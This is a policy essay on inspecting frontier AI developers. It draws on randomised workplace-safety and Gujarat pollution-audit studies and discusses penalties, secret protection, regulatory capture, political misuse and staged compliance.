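A fixed fine is unlikely to influence a frontier developer. The maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53 is less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company subject to its main duties. A penalty based on worldwide turnover, as in the EU, grows with the company. The penalty also needs to increase each day a company refuses a demand, or the company may find it worthwhile to delay complying until after a release.

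The penalty for withholding a document should be at least as large as the penalty for whatever the document would reveal. Otherwise a company that has broken the rules is better off hiding the evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. An inspector could likewise presume that a monitoring system is inadequate until the company supplies the system's logs.

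Holding up a model's release would be the strongest incentive for a developer to cooperate. Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* proposes banning companies from certain activities, such as training a model above a set size, unless they submit to supervision. This would work much like a bank's licence. Under Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint, a developer would have to stop further development or deployment while it and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate. That would give officials considerable power even when they are wrong, so the law would need a short deadline for resolving such disputes.

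### A randomised trial of workplace inspections

Nobody has run a controlled trial of inspections at AI companies. The best evidence comes from other industries, including a study of California's workplace safety regulator. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) explains that a simple comparison of inspected and uninspected companies can be very misleading, because inspectors usually visit workplaces after accidents or complaints. The same problem affected the study of English hospitals.

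California chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for safety inspections. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that were not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. Levine (2012) told Congress that the researchers had found no effect on employment or wages and no damage to sales, credit ratings or companies' survival.

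Harvard's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries With No Detectable Job Loss* (2012) is good evidence that inspectors with a right of entry can reduce harm without noticeably hurting the business. But the inspectors were enforcing detailed rules about familiar hazards, and workplace injuries are common enough to count. AI has no equally settled rules, and the worst accidents it might cause are rare or have never happened. The companies in the study also had only one plant each, and losing a few days to an inspector may cost them less than a delayed release would cost a frontier developer.

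More inspections do not always help much. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers doubled the rate of inspections at some factories, choosing the extra visits at random. Compliance with pollution limits improved only slightly, apparently because the regulator's inspectors were already better than random selection at picking out the worst polluters. An AI regulator could regularly examine every frontier developer but should leave its staff time to follow up on anything suspicious.

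### The Gujarat audit experiment

Alongside the inspection experiment, the same researchers tested who should choose and pay private auditors. Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, although the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

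Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In one group, plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- they assigned auditors to plants at random;
- they paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund;
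- independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings;
- in the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements more closely earned more.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the limit. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when 59 per cent actually did, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues. The new system made false reports of compliance about 80 per cent less likely. Auditors who worked in both groups at the same time reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement did not come just from hiring more honest people. Plants in the reformed group also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

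These results are a strong warning about the White House Accord, under which each AI company hires its own auditor. The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the results do not show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the findings may not apply to other industries. Two engineers with the same equipment should get similar pollution readings, but two auditors could honestly disagree about whether a company's managers listen to warnings. The Gujarat regulator could also close a plant or cut off its electricity, which gave owners a reason to care about an honest report.

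Parts of the package could still work for AI. An independent team could repeat a sample of an auditor's model tests, or reread a sample of the messages the auditor had reviewed. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for level 3 audits. In the last phase of Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan, the developer would choose one auditor for each type of risk and the government would assign another, so that each auditor's report could be checked against the other's. Random assignment might be harder, because few organisations are qualified to audit a frontier developer and many of them have already worked for one.

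### Theft of models and secrets

Every inspector with access to a developer's systems is another person a spy could bribe or hack. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They also cite the theft of data from Capital One, an American bank, as an example of a reviewer misusing access. That example is doubtful, because prosecutors said the thief, a former Amazon engineer, found the weakness with a scanning tool. The general risk is still real, and a stolen model could do far more damage than stolen bank records.

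Inspectors rarely need to take anything sensitive away. They can work in the company's offices on the company's devices, with a record of every file they open, and different inspectors can handle different secrets. In the test case, they could read the engineers' warnings without accessing the model's weights. Companies already let outside lawyers and financial auditors see confidential material under similar restrictions.

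Technology can also protect some tests. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) described an evaluation in which the testers could not see the model's weights and the company could not see the questions. The testers came from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), where Brundage works. The two sides approved the code that would run, then sent the encrypted model and questions to a sealed part of Google's cloud. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the results, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The test used a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and a prepared set of questions, whereas an investigator needs to be able to ask new questions based on what earlier answers reveal.

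*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests using AI to screen a company's code, experiment logs and documents and show inspectors only the possible violations. This would protect secrets and save time, but inspectors would have to be sure that nobody had manipulated the screening system. Screening would also work better for finding banned research than for judging whether a manager had taken a warning seriously.

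### Staff who stop writing things down

If engineers know that inspectors may read their messages, they may soften their warnings or give them in person. Homewood and colleagues expect some staff to move sensitive discussions to channels that nobody can trace. This would harm safety as well as inspection, because a manager is more likely to forget a spoken warning.

Financial regulators have faced this problem for years. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* notes that finance workers may not use personal email or messaging services to discuss business, so that supervisors can obtain their communications. American regulators have fined financial firms more than $2 billion since 2021 for breaking or poorly enforcing such rules. The fines show that regulators can enforce the rules but also that many bankers ignored them, and no rule can prevent unrecorded conversations in person.

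The law should make it safer for employees to put a warning in writing than to stay silent. An engineer who records a concern should have legal protection from retaliation, and a manager who receives one should have to reply in writing. Inspectors should not treat a large number of recorded concerns as a sign of a bad company, because companies would soon respond by recording fewer.

### Inspectors who know less than the inspected

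AI companies can pay far more than governments, and their staff know the systems better than any visiting inspector. Private reviewers also have gaps in their expertise. Homewood and colleagues judge that the big accounting firms know how to review compliance but know little about frontier AI, while specialist AI evaluators have the opposite problem, so they suggest combining the two.

A government could build similar teams. Wills thinks public service and real decision-making power would attract some talented people despite lower pay, and Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes using the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory. Inspectors do not need to match the company's best engineers in every field. Someone who can follow a warning through a company's records, and call on a specialist to explain it, could investigate the test case. The Davis-Besse inspectors lacked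 such specialist help, and the hospital regulator's reorganisation broke up the teams that had provided it.

An agency to inspect AI developers would be small, though it would need many scarce experts. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* reports that the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank groups in 2014, and it counts only three to six American companies at the AI frontier. In a fictional scenario from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a team of 10 to 12 examiners is assigned to the twelfth company under federal supervision. Twelve such teams would need up to 144 examiners, plus the specialists who test models.

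### Regulators who grow too close to companies

Permanent teams of examiners learn a company well, but they may come to see its problems as its managers do, and some will hope for a job there. Wills considers this risk particularly serious when companies pay much more than the government. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* lists his proposed remedies, which include moving supervisors at least every five years and making them wait several years before joining a company they supervised. He also suggests examining the same issue at several companies at once and appointing someone to argue against the team's conclusions.

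Moving examiners every five years wastes some of what they have learned, and a long wait before they can take an industry job could deter good candidates. Comparing several companies on the same question has fewer drawbacks. An examiner who has grown used to one developer's slow response to warnings would notice if another responded within a day.

The danger may be greater if the industry runs the regulator. Thomas (2026) proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which brokers fund and the federal government supervises. Google adopted the idea in June 2026, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded version in July. Such a body could pay competitive salaries, but the money would come from the companies it inspected. An official inspector would still need the power to repeat the body's work without its permission.

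### Political misuse

A government could use inspections to punish a company that criticised it, help a favoured competitor, or find out which employees had spoken to journalists. Wills accepts that supervisors with wide discretion may act arbitrarily. In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the Trump administration was regularly blocking model releases without specifying its criteria.

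But that happened without an inspection law. Officials who can pressure companies informally may face fewer limits than officials who must point to a statute. A good law would restrict inspectors to safety and security, forbid them from passing information to other agencies for unrelated purposes, and require them to record every demand so that a court or legislative committee could review it. It would also give the power to stop a model to a different official from the inspector who collects evidence.

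Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes letting senior officials named in the law halt a model immediately in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The whole law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. These limits would make it harder for the government to punish a developer with a long, unexplained delay, though they would not stop a government willing to ignore the courts.

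### A culture staged for the visit

Managers who know when an inspection is coming can tell staff what to say, tidy up the records and run the monitoring system perfectly for a week. The Gujarat plants knew when their auditors were coming, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that some may have run their pollution controls especially for the visit. A healthy safety culture is even easier to fake for a day, because much of the evidence for it is what people say.

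A year of records is hard to fake. An inspector can pick warnings at random from the past year and check how long each took to get a reply, who made the decision, and whether the engineer's account matches the manager's. Brundage and colleagues recommend examining governance and safety culture in depth once or twice a year, with extra reviews after incidents and major releases. Permanent examiners could also notice gradual changes. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's fictional example, they see that a safety evaluation that used to take six weeks now takes two, and ask why. The company might have a good explanation, such as better software, which the examiners could check by rerunning the old evaluation.
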